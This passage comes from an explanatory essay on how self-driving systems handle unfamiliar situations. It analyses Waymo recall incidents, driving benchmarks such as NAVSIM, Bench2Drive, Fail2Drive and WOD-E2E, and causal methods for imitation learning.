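The distinction is less clear in a system that learned from human drivers, which may contain no separate number for $C$. The weight it gives to a closed lane is then implicit in what those drivers did. That weight may be wrong because the recordings contained few moments in which a closed lane and another hazard called for different actions. The problem would then be a shortage of examples of such conflicts rather than of cones. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its ranking is written by hand, learned, or a mixture.

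Waymo told NHTSA that the June software improved both recognition and ranking, and also slowed the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Slowing is a sensible precaution because it reduces the danger to workers while the classification is still uncertain. The filing doesn't specify how many of the seven Bay Area cases were due to recognition and how many to ranking. For the Phoenix cars, it reports only a failure to recognise the ramp signs.

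### Police on the road

The Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass a traffic break. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can overtake and a gap opens up ahead for crews to clear debris or an accident. The motoring journalist Mack Hogan had never heard of one when he moved to California. He writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind because a police car swerving with its lights on "probably isn't looking for a race". The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get by, until the police blocked it.

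This is the closest example in the public record of the sceptic's argument playing out on a road. Hogan worked out what the police wanted without a precedent, while software with far more driving experience failed to. But Hogan had spent years learning what police lights mean, so in that sense he did have a precedent. The scene also didn't strictly require judgement. A short rule such as "never overtake a police car that is blocking the road with its lights on" would have been enough, although the software would still have had to recognise several patrol cars as one moving barrier.

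Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, concerning situations where an officer directs cars by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a crash on 8 May 2026 prompted the recall. An officer at a junction waved a Waymo car to a stop, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

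The car recognised the officer and obeyed, but it did not keep following the instruction after a lorry hid the officer from view. In the earlier examples with officers, everything relevant was in the present scene, whereas here the car needed to remember an order it had already been given. A policy that looks only at the current images cannot represent an earlier order to wait, however many officers it has trained on. Waymo's software presumably keeps some memory of what it has seen, since it has to track hidden vehicles, but in this case it did not retain the officer's order.

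Hogan lists similar questions, such as what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. He expects Waymo to solve them one at a time, "recall by recall". Koopman doubted that this cycle of driving, failing and fixing would converge if the tail of rare situations is heavy.

### School buses and floods

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo gives an unusually detailed explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

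Waymo had built in a feature to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The feature caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated, while waiting for a school bus, that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and "reasoned that it should proceed".

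The cars already had a rule for stopped school buses and had applied it, until an update elsewhere in the software let a second sensible rule, to keep out of the bus's way, override it. A human driver who knows why the bus has stopped would see that the bus is not trying to get past. One could call this a failure of judgement, since the purpose of the stop arm settles the conflict, but the law settles it too, and the fix simply ranked staying still for the bus above keeping out of its way.

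Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing doesn't give that rate. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the known incidents came after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

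On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy was to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

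Slowing down is a strange response to water that may be too deep, because the car can cross shallow water at a moderate speed and should stop for deep water. Going in slowly could result from averaging "stop" and "carry on", as in the kernel example earlier. It could also result from a hand-written rule that set the threshold for stopping too high or was written with puddles in mind. The filing is consistent with either explanation.

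### The car on the railway tracks

In San Diego, a driverless car on a level crossing reversed and broke through a lowered gate to get off the tracks. The law forbids the car to cross a lowered gate, so out of context this could look like another failure.

Once the gate was down, though, driving through it was the right thing to do. The gate is there to keep vehicles away from trains, and breaking it to get off the tracks serves that purpose better than staying on them. Safety campaigns teach human drivers to do the same if the gates trap them. Any fault lies in how the car came to be on the tracks when the gate came down. A driver makes a common and serious mistake by entering a crossing without room to clear it on the far side, but is not at fault if trapped there by a sudden obstruction.

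It is harder to tell whether the car used judgement. It may have only compared the penalty for hitting a gate with the penalty for staying in the path of a train, which doesn't require understanding what gates are for. Or a remote worker may have told it to reverse.

By one of Waymo's two explanations, the cars on 18 May also crossed a barrier because avoiding another hazard had priority. If so, the software treated $pC$ as less than $H$ in the formula above, both on the tracks and among the cones. On the tracks, $H$ was enormous and leaving endangered nobody the barrier protected, whereas the cones protected people working on the road. If a developer responded to the work-zone incidents by making every barrier nearly impassable, the next car on the tracks might stay in front of a train. The penalty has to depend on what the barrier is for. Software with a separate entry for each kind of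 barrier will work well only for the kinds that someone has listed.

### Whether these are edge cases

Engineers call a situation at or beyond the limits of what a system was built to handle an "edge case", and companies tend to use that term or similar ones for their failures. Waymo attributed the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances". NHTSA took the opposite view in a letter of 8 July 2026, saying that emergency scenes are not rare. Hogan says much the same about officers directing traffic by hand, which is common at big events and during power cuts.

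Part of the disagreement is about whether to count one passenger's rides or the whole fleet's. Waymo provides over half a million rides a week. Suppose that one ride in 10,000 passes an officer directing traffic. A passenger who takes two rides a week would see this about once a century, while the fleet would encounter it about 50 times a week. Waymo trains its software for the whole fleet.

NHTSA has the stronger argument on the point that matters for safety. An operator can plan for anything its fleet meets weekly, and the numbers don't support excusing such an event as an edge case. Road works are an even clearer example. Waymo had searched its own logs for construction zones when it built WOD-E2E, so it had recordings of them and knew that they were difficult. Crews also plan most closures in advance, and Waymo described the Phoenix zones as "pre-planned". CBS News reports that Waymo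 cars also disrupted traffic at San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, an event whose date is known in advance.

The industry's argument still has some merit. Cones, signs, barriers and people can be arranged in so many ways that a car can have thousands of recordings of construction zones without a close match for the one ahead. That variety is a reason to call the task hard, but it doesn't make the task unprecedented.

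### New events, new forms and bad weighing

The incidents seem to have had one of three causes: the cars faced a kind of event they had probably not encountered before, a familiar kind of event took an unfamiliar form, or the software recognised a familiar kind of event but weighed it badly.

| Incident | Most likely group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highway Patrol traffic break | New kind, or nearly | Known to the police, but perhaps new to the cars |
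| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Familiar kind, new form | The cars did not recognise the signs |
| Officer hidden by traffic | Familiar kind, new form | The car obeyed until it lost sight of the officer |
| Cones in the Bay Area, 18 May | New form or bad weighing | Waymo gave both causes |
| School buses | Bad weighing | The cars yielded, then gave priority to not blocking the bus |
| Flooded road | Bad weighing | The car detected the water and drove on |

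The fireworks scene is missing because too little is known about what the cars did there, and the rail crossing is missing because the only driving action known from that scene may have been correct.

Only the traffic break comes close to being unprecedented, and even that is doubtful, since Waymo had driven on California freeways for a year. In the failures Waymo has said most about, those with the school buses and the flood, the car had already detected what mattered. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says something similar in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), that an automated car can identify everything on the roadway but often "it can't understand context". His remark fits the school buses well but the ramp signs badly, because there the cars missed something on the roadway.

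These incidents are weaker evidence for the argument about precedents than they seem. Most of the failures occurred where there were many similar examples, whereas the sceptic predicts failure where there are none. They suggest that the harder problem is deciding which of two known considerations should take priority. That is close to judgement as defined at the start, except that in most of these cases a rule already gave the answer.

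The sample is also badly skewed toward failures. An incident becomes public when someone films it, police write a citation, or the company files a recall. Nobody files anything when a car handles an unprecedented scene well, so there may have been thousands of such scenes or very few.

Outsiders also do not know what produced any particular movement. Waymo's software is not public, and its filings use general terms ("determined", "reasoned") that could describe either a learned network or a list of written priorities. Sometimes a person was involved. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. Someone who saw only the video would probably have blamed the software. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator would need the car's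 log of what it had detected and any messages from remote staff. The investigator would then have to replay the scene with one thing changed, such as the same cones with no hazard ahead, or the same junction with the officer in view throughout.

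## Controlled tests of driving models on unseen situations

In a simulator, researchers can replay a scene with one thing changed, which is rarely possible on a real road. If a driving model handles the original scene but fails the altered one, the change is the likely cause. Few benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, work this way. Most benchmarks built on CARLA, the dominant simulator in academic driving research, test a model on the same kinds of scene it trained on, with the same cars, cones and pedestrians. A high score may therefore reflect memory of those scenes.

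### Three ways to score a driving model

An open-loop test compares the model's planned path with the path a human driver took next in a recording. On nuScenes, a popular collection of recordings, the main measure is the average distance between the two paths over the next three seconds. These tests cost little to run and use real images, but they don't test how the model handles the results of its own mistakes.

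NAVSIM adds a short simulation. The model gets images from one moment of a real drive and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the first version, NAVSIMv1, the score has the form

$$\text{no collision at fault} \times \text{stays on the road} \times \text{weighted average of safety margin, progress and comfort}.$$

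Because of the multiplication, good progress cannot make up for a crash.

In a closed-loop test, the model has to keep driving from wherever its last action took it. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA, covering 44 kinds of interaction. Its success rate is the share of routes the car completes without an infraction. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions.

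### Planning without cameras

A planner with no view of the road did as well on nuScenes as planners that used cameras. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a small network only the car's own past path, speed and similar readings. Its average distance from the driver's path was about 20% smaller than that of the planners they compared it with.

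In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path as well, leaving the car's current motion and a navigation command. They also measured how often each planned path hit the edge of the road.

| Planner | Average distance from the driver's path | Paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Carry straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
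| Small network, no cameras | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| UniAD, with cameras and the car's motion | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD, with cameras and the car's motion | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| VAD, with blank images | 0.46 m | 3.7% |

When given blank images, VAD could not detect any objects, but its average distance from the driver's path increased by only 9 cm. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images intact raised that distance to more than three metres.

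One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. Another is that a car's motion often reveals what its driver has decided. A driver who has seen an officer's raised palm is already braking, so a model that continues the braking is scored as correct even if it did not detect the officer.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing as fast and attributes its problems to the choice of test data and measures. The road-edge results partly support this, since a better measure exposed a weakness that was not visible in the distance measure. But no measure can show what a model would have done if the driver had not already started to react.

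### Driving from memory

NAVSIM's designers tried to close this loophole by removing scenes that a car could handle at constant speed. A small network without cameras scores only 66.4 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. In August 2026, however, researchers at Bosch and the University of Lübeck found another way to score well without seeing the traffic.

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) started with DrivoR, a planner that turns camera images into a compact representation and chooses among 64 candidate paths. They stored its representations of scenes from the training drives, along with where each scene was recorded. At test time, they replaced the camera input with up to ten stored representations from within 20 metres, each from a different drive and most recorded weeks before or after the test scene. These could provide information about lanes,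 crossings and how busy the place usually was, but not about the cars and people in the test scene.

| Test | With cameras | With memories | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIMv2, with reacting traffic | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM, closed loop on mostly straight roads | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with extra road users inserted | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
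| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIMv1, the memory planner avoided at-fault collisions almost as well as the planner with cameras. It drove more slowly where traffic was usually dense, and a slow car is unlikely to hit anything within four seconds. When it stopped correctly at a red light, the car had usually begun braking before the test started, and the planner needed only the memory of a crossing ahead to keep braking.

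These advantages disappear on Bench2Drive, where every scenario begins with the car standing still and the routes are much longer. The memory planner completed only 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. Those 21 included all five routes on which a vehicle cuts in from a motorway slip road, which the planner handled by always slowing down there. The HUGSIM results suggest that a long drive is not a demanding test if little happens on it.

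The experiment shows that a planner can score highly on NAVSIM without being able to react to current traffic, but not that camera-based planners also drive from memory. Löwens and colleagues tested that possibility by training the ordinary camera version of DrivoR without any drives from Pittsburgh and then testing it there. If it had relied on having memorized the city, its score should have dropped, but it rose from 39.0 to 42.7 on NAVSIMv2. Removing two of the simulated towns from the Bench2Drive training data also did not hurt performance.

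*WTR-Drive* (2026) reports 94.66 on NAVSIMv1, nearly matching the human drivers, but a planner with no view of the traffic scores less than four points lower. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.2 on NAVSIMv1 but a driving score of only 72.2 on Bench2Drive.

### Changing one thing at a time

Closed-loop testing stops a model from relying on the human driver's reactions, but it doesn't make the scenes new. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) addressed this with 200 short CARLA routes in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same stretch of road, traffic and destination. One contains a standard CARLA scene or ordinary driving, and the other adds a single novelty from one of 17 new classes of scene. The rules forbid training on the new scenes, although a model may have learned about animals or walls from other data.

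Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, and their success rates were on average 15 percentage points lower on the new routes, a relative drop of 22.8%. SimLingo, which builds on a model that handles images and text, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a drop of 24 percentage points, or 31%.

For a closer look, they combined the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) into a harmonic mean, which *BLUE* (2026), a later driving model tested on the same routes, writes as

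$$HM = \frac{2 \cdot DS \cdot SR}{DS + SR}.$$

A model that never succeeds scores zero, no matter how far it drives along the route. The four strongest learned models handled some kinds of novelty well and others badly.

| What the new scene requires | Example | Average change in the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring something irrelevant | Roadworks beside the road | −4% |
| Slowing or stopping for an unfamiliar thing | An animal crossing instead of a pedestrian | −7% |
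| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | A parked car at an odd angle | −34% |
| An unfamiliar behaviour | Waiting at a completely blocked road | −53.6% |

In the most extreme scene, a wall stood across the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to match the road in the photograph. TransFuser++ also had lidar, which measures the distance to a surface regardless of what is printed on it, but still drove into the wall.

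### When perception was not the problem

Perception alone could explain the failures at the printed wall, but not those at the ordinary blocked roads, where trucks, vans or hay bales closed the whole road and the car had to wait a minute until the simulator removed them. PlanT 2.0, one of the four models, gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator instead of using cameras, yet its score fell by 69.5%, more than any other model's. TransFuser++ sometimes detected the vehicle in front correctly but still planned to continue at full speed.

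The training scenes contained only obstacles that a car could get past, so a model that matches the scene to its training has no example of waiting. The results for roadworks fit this explanation. PlanT 2.0's score dropped from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++'s score dropped from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign. The two models had learned to respond to different parts of the standard roadworks, and neither responded reliably to something being in the way.

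Matching can also work when new things look different from familiar ones. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs make them look a little like pedestrians, than to pigs and crocodiles. For stopping and slowing, the models evidently represent many new things as similar to familiar ones. This supports the earlier point that success depends on what a network treats as similar, and the crocodile is an example of how a poor measure of similarity can lead to failure.

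A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data lost only 1.7% on the new scenes, which shows that a car can complete the routes. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover those scenes, so we can't use the result to judge whether rules generalise better than learning. A fair comparison would freeze the rules before anyone designed the scenes.

Other training methods have since done better. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trained a model on its own simulated drives, including the moments before a takeover. On the new Fail2Drive scenes, the model's success rate was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. The model slowed and stopped at blocked roads, although the standard CARLA set did not include that exact scene. The paper suggests that the model learned to slow down whenever something blocks its path. This is plausible, but a removal test would be needed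 to confirm it.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, combined existing driving models with a small image-and-text model and a library of programmed skills, such as passing an obstacle and returning to the lane. They improved the skills in stages, using AI coding agents that studied records of earlier test drives, which for the final stage included drives on Fail2Drive. No network's weights changed, but the system as a whole had now been developed using Fail2Drive's scenes, so the benchmark no longer tested it on unseen situations. They kept a separate benchmark, Longest6, out of this process. The finished system raised one model's driving score on Longest6 from 25 to 52 and SimLingo's from 22 to 47, which is better evidence that the skills carry over.

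### Waymo's rare scenes

WOD-E2E, the dataset of rare scenes that Waymo selected from its logs, tests models on scenes from real roads instead of simulated ones. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, with 1,505 reserved for testing. Its construction category includes uniformed people directing traffic, so it is unusually relevant to the example of the officer at the red light.

The test is open-loop, but it does not treat the recorded driver's path as the only right answer. For each scene, trained raters scored three possible paths out of 10. They took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. If $s$ is the rating of one of these paths, Xu and colleagues give a model's plan the score

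$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)},$$

where $d$ measures how far the plan is from the rated path, as a multiple of the permitted deviation. Five seconds ahead, at 40 km/h or more, a plan may deviate by 7.2 metres along the road or 1.8 metres sideways without losing points. A plan that ends up nine metres too far along a path rated 10 has $d = 1.25$ and scores 5.6. The model gets the best score from the three paths, averaged over two moments, and never less than 4.

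The raters' score is a clear improvement on distance from the driver's path. When Xu and colleagues ran the rated paths in a simulator with reacting traffic, the best path by the raters' score was also the best by the simulator's measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the best published score, 8.135, for a model that writes out its reasoning before planning. GGDriver, which learned by imitation alone and uses no language, scored 8.110. The strongest of the 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe scored 7.986, about 0.15 points below the best score a year later.

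An average of 8.1 could come from slightly imperfect plans in every scene, or from plans worth 9.5 in three quarters of the scenes and the minimum of 4 in the rest, where a car might be driving into a flood. Results are lower on a subset of hand-picked difficult scenes. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 7.251 on these scenes for a version that scores 8.060 overall.

Most of these scenes are rare but not unprecedented, because the training set contains 2,037 segments selected in the same way. The car's recent motion may also reveal part of the answer, as on nuScenes. Raters looked for the earliest moment when the critical event was visible, but they were also instructed to choose a moment when the car had already begun to react. Xu and colleagues describe this as a way to avoid bias from past motion, but it seems likely to add some. Löwens and colleagues could not run their memory test on WOD-E2E,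 because the dataset does not include each car's location.

### Testing for judgement

Fail2Drive mostly tests whether a model has learned simple rules well enough to apply them to new objects. The rule "do not drive into something that fills the road" is enough to handle both the wall and the hay bales. A test of judgement would need scenes in which two considerations conflict and the training data contains no rule for which one takes priority.

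The paired design can accommodate this. At the junction where one officer waves the car on and another holds up her palm, the tester could keep both gestures the same and change only whether an ambulance is stuck behind the car. If the ambulance is there, the car should pull forward and stop short of the raised palm. If it isn't, waiting does little harm and is probably safer. A model that had learned to creep forward whenever officers disagree would pass only the version with the ambulance. As in the experiments with the addition table, the tester would also have to keep this scene and its close equivalents, such as an officer and a road worker who disagree, out of the training data.

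The score has to reward the right decision, but ordinary driving scores sometimes don't. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) made models drive between two parked cars and gradually narrowed the gap until it closed. When the gap was too small, SimLingo hit the parked cars in every run and averaged 52.2 points, while the models that stopped every time averaged about 40. The score deducted more for an unfinished route than for the collision. Fail2Drive avoids this problem by clearing the road after a minute, so that a car that waits can finish.

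Bulat and colleagues use measurements to decide the right answer for each version. For obstacles they measure the gap in advance, and for oncoming traffic they measure the time between the cars that actually appeared in the simulation. They then calculate

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}) + P(\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked})\big).$$

A car that never attempts a gap scores 0.5. The best learned model scored 0.60 and the rule-based expert 0.74. Models that reliably stopped at a closed gap still rarely waited for a break in oncoming traffic. The expert hit the obstacle in every run of one set of scenes that a car could physically get through, so an expert's failure does not show that a scene is unsolvable.

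Measurements cannot determine the right answer at the two-officer junction, so the tester would have to judge a model's choice by what competent drivers agree on or by its outcome. Since developers learn from any published test, someone would also have to keep writing new scenes and keep them secret until the models were final.

### From the simulator to the fleet

A model's score on one test does not reliably predict its score on another, even in the same simulator. SimLingo has a driving score of about 85 on Bench2Drive but 22 on Longest6. Part of the difference may arise because penalties multiply over Longest6's longer routes.

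The step from CARLA to a real fleet is much larger. CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They argue that robustness there is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. "Necessary" may be too strong, since a car could fail on a simulated crocodile because of how the simulator draws it, but handle a real one. The models they tested also had far less driving data than a company like Waymo. The 22.8% drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much worse a robotaxi does in a new situation.

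The kind of failure seen in controlled tests is more likely to carry over to real roads than its frequency. TransFuser++ detected a vehicle and planned a path into it, and a Waymo car detected deep water and drove into it. Both cases show that a system can detect a hazard and still choose the wrong action, though the causes may differ.

Simulators built from recordings of real drives look more like the real world. In AlpaSim, one such simulator, Seo and Joa's system completed 262 of 300 scenes without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, compared with 252 for the model it was built on. Bulat and colleagues consider such simulators to require too much computation for the many repeated runs their method needs, and say that nobody has yet found a way to certify which gaps in them are passable.

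A fleet operator could avoid much of this uncertainty by training a copy of its software on data without large animals, then testing it on paired scenes, such as the same road with and without an elephant.

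## Causal models: predicting what an action would change

A network trained on recordings of driving learns which things tend to occur together. A causal model also represents which of them cause the others, so a car with one could predict the effect of an action that no recorded driver took. At the junction where two officers disagree, for instance, it could predict that staying put would keep the ambulance trapped.

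### A hazard, a pedal and a lamp

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. A causal graph of this car has an arrow from "hazard ahead" to "driver brakes" and another from "driver brakes" to "lamp on", but no arrow from "lamp on" to anything else. Drivers also brake for other reasons, such as a turn, so the graph has another arrow from "other reason" to "driver brakes".

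Structural equations specify how each variable gets its value. Let $H$, $R$, $B$ and $L$ stand for the hazard, the other reason, braking and the lamp, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if not. Then

$$B = \max(H, R), \qquad L = B.$$

Unlike ordinary equations, these work in one direction only. Pressing the pedal lights the lamp, but lighting the lamp does not press the pedal.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 moments. A hazard is present in 200 of them and, independently, another reason to brake is present in 100. Both are present in 20, so the driver brakes in 280 moments, and the lamp is on in the same 280.

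| Kind of question | Example | Moments | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The lamp is on. Is the driver braking? | 280 of 280 | 100% |
| Intervening | Someone switches the lamp on by hand. Is the driver braking? | 280 of 1,000 | 28% |
| Intervening | Someone removes all hazards. Is the driver braking? | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Asking what would have happened | The driver braked. Would she have braked without a hazard? | 100 of 280 | 36% |

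To calculate the effect of an intervention, we delete the equation for the variable we intervene on and set its value ourselves. Researchers write switching on the lamp as $do(L=1)$. Deleting $L = B$ doesn't change the equation for braking, so the driver brakes in 28% of moments whether or not someone has switched on the lamp.

The last row is a counterfactual, a question about how a particular moment would have gone if something had been different. Crash investigators ask such questions. We know that the driver braked, so she had at least one reason to. That makes it more likely than usual that she had a reason other than a hazard, which is why the answer is 36% rather than 10%.

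The log alone is not enough to tell which way the arrows point. A model in which the lamp makes drivers brake would fit the 1,000 moments equally well. To rule it out, someone has to switch the lamp on by hand or already know how cars work.

### Why more information can make an imitator drive worse

Nothing in imitation learning makes a network rely on the hazard rather than the lamp. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains five stretches of braking, each 20 frames long, and the lamp lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake if the lamp is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it ends, so it matches the driver in 99% of frames. But when a network following this rule drives, it never brakes, because the lamp stays off until the network brakes and the network does not brake until the lamp is on.

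This is causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues point out that its telltale symptom is an imitator performing worse when it has more information. They cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two otherwise identical networks, only one of which received the car's past path. The network with the history predicted held-out human driving better. But the one without it drove 86% further by the study's distance measure and had about half as many collisions (3.4 compared with 6.5), although results varied a lot between runs.

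The planners that did well on nuScenes with blank images probably benefited from the same kind of cue. However, removing the history to fix this would also discard information that a car sometimes needs. For example, the Waymo car that lost sight of an officer behind traffic needed to remember his order.

De Haan and colleagues trained imitators on five simple control tasks and video games, with and without access to the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. But when they had to act themselves, those shown the previous action either needed many more demonstrations or failed completely.

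To fix the problem, the researchers first trained a single network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it learned a policy for every possible guess about which inputs were causes. With 30 inputs, as in the game Pong, there are about a billion guesses. They then ran the network with different subsets and used its scores to estimate how much each input helped. On two of the control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong and one other game, it restored performance to the level of an imitator trained without the number.

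They did not test the repair on driving. A wrong guess on the road could cause a crash, so a developer would have to run the trials in a simulator. Other methods need less experimenting. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with imitators that copy the previous action, and works from recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, start the system in different states to find out which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert.

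### Using a driver's gaze

Recordings can also include evidence of what the driver was responding to. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's eyes during 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator and trained a network to respond most strongly to the parts of the image where they looked. Its improvement over plain imitation was 76% larger than the next best method's.

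Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, replaced the eye tracker with a model that handles images and text, using it to pick out the objects that mattered for each action. In some tests, they drew a fake brake light and steering arrows on every frame, which the network could wrongly learn to rely on. They report a 104% improvement over plain imitation across their CARLA experiments. However, they tested on only 20 routes, and had also used half of them in training.

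Gaze can show that a driver was watching the officer and not the lamp, but not what she concluded. Drivers also look at things that don't affect their decisions. As Banayeeanzade and colleagues note, ignoring misleading cues is not enough, because a network that always outputs the same action ignores them too.

### Auditing a finished planner

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks an already trained planner by deleting one detected object at a time from the planner's internal description of the scene and measuring how far the planned path moves. It then compares each object's influence with a rough physical estimate of whether the object could affect the car. The estimate depends on whether the object is in or heading for the car's path, how soon the two would collide, and what kind of object it is.

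If $\tilde{I}$ is the influence and $\rho$ the physical relevance, both between 0 and 1, the core of the score is

$$\tilde{I}\,(1-\rho).$$

Suppose a parked trailer well off the road has an influence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0. It scores 0.9, so the audit flags it. Suppose a car directly ahead has an influence of 1 and a relevance of 0.9. It scores only 0.1, and a further rule prevents the audit from flagging any object with such high relevance.

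In an artificial test where the researchers knew which objects mattered, the audit scored 0.92 on a measure that penalises both missed cues and false alarms, compared with 0.50 for the next best method. They also audited SparseDrive, a planner trained on real recordings. On average, relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones, but in some frames an irrelevant one changed the planned path as much as a relevant one. Hiding the irrelevant ones changed the standard open-loop scores by less than 10 cm, so the problem would not have shown up in those scores.

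Guo and colleagues use physics because statistics alone cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence that holds in every training environment. For example, if every officer in the recordings wears a yellow jacket, a network might learn to respond to the jacket instead of the officer. More recordings of the same kind won't help, and neither will comparing cities. The developer needs examples of officers without the jacket or of other people wearing it, or knowledge from outside the data.

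The physical estimate uses outside knowledge, but only about collisions. An officer standing still on the pavement with her palm raised is not in the car's path, so the formula gives her a relevance near zero. If the planner rightly responded to her signal, the audit could flag this as a mistake. A complete audit would also need to model an officer's authority to direct traffic.

### When someone supplies the causal graph

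Some methods start with a causal graph that a person has drawn. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) train an imitator to copy an expert that steers a simulated ant-like robot through a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that wind disturbs. The wind also pushes the robot, so in the demonstrations the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns. An ordinary imitator learns to turn when the compass points east, and hits walls once the wind changes.

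With the graph, an algorithm can work out which inputs are safe to use. Here it keeps the robot's position, speed and joint angles and drops the compass. Across a set of these tasks, the new methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate, while methods that ignored causes almost always failed. Earlier causal methods reached 84% to 89% of the expert's performance in a medium-sized maze but only 13% to 71% in a large one.

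The researchers designed these environments around hidden influences and gave the algorithm the correct causal graph, so the results show how much causal knowledge helps a system that already has it. Drivers respond to things that the car may not record, such as a siren. A graph that leaves out the siren could lead the algorithm to keep the wrong inputs.

### Looking for what stays the same

Comparing places is a way to look for causes without intervening. Drivers brake for pedestrians everywhere, while the link between braking and bus stops may vary from city to city. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues built a training method on this idea, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It divides a network into a representation $\Phi$ and a predictor $w$ that works from it. If $R_e$ is the average error in environment $e$, the objective is

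$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ is the best predictor for } \Phi \text{ in every } e.$$

Plain training minimises the same sum without the condition.

Suppose the drivers in two cities brake half the time. Predicting that a driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the road is right 75% of the time in both cities. Predicting that a driver brakes exactly when there is a bus stop is right 90% of the time in one city and 80% in the other. A network trained in the ordinary way on both cities follows the bus stop when the two cues disagree, because the bus stop is right more often. In a third city where the bus stop is right only 10% of the time, the network would be wrong in nine cases out of ten.

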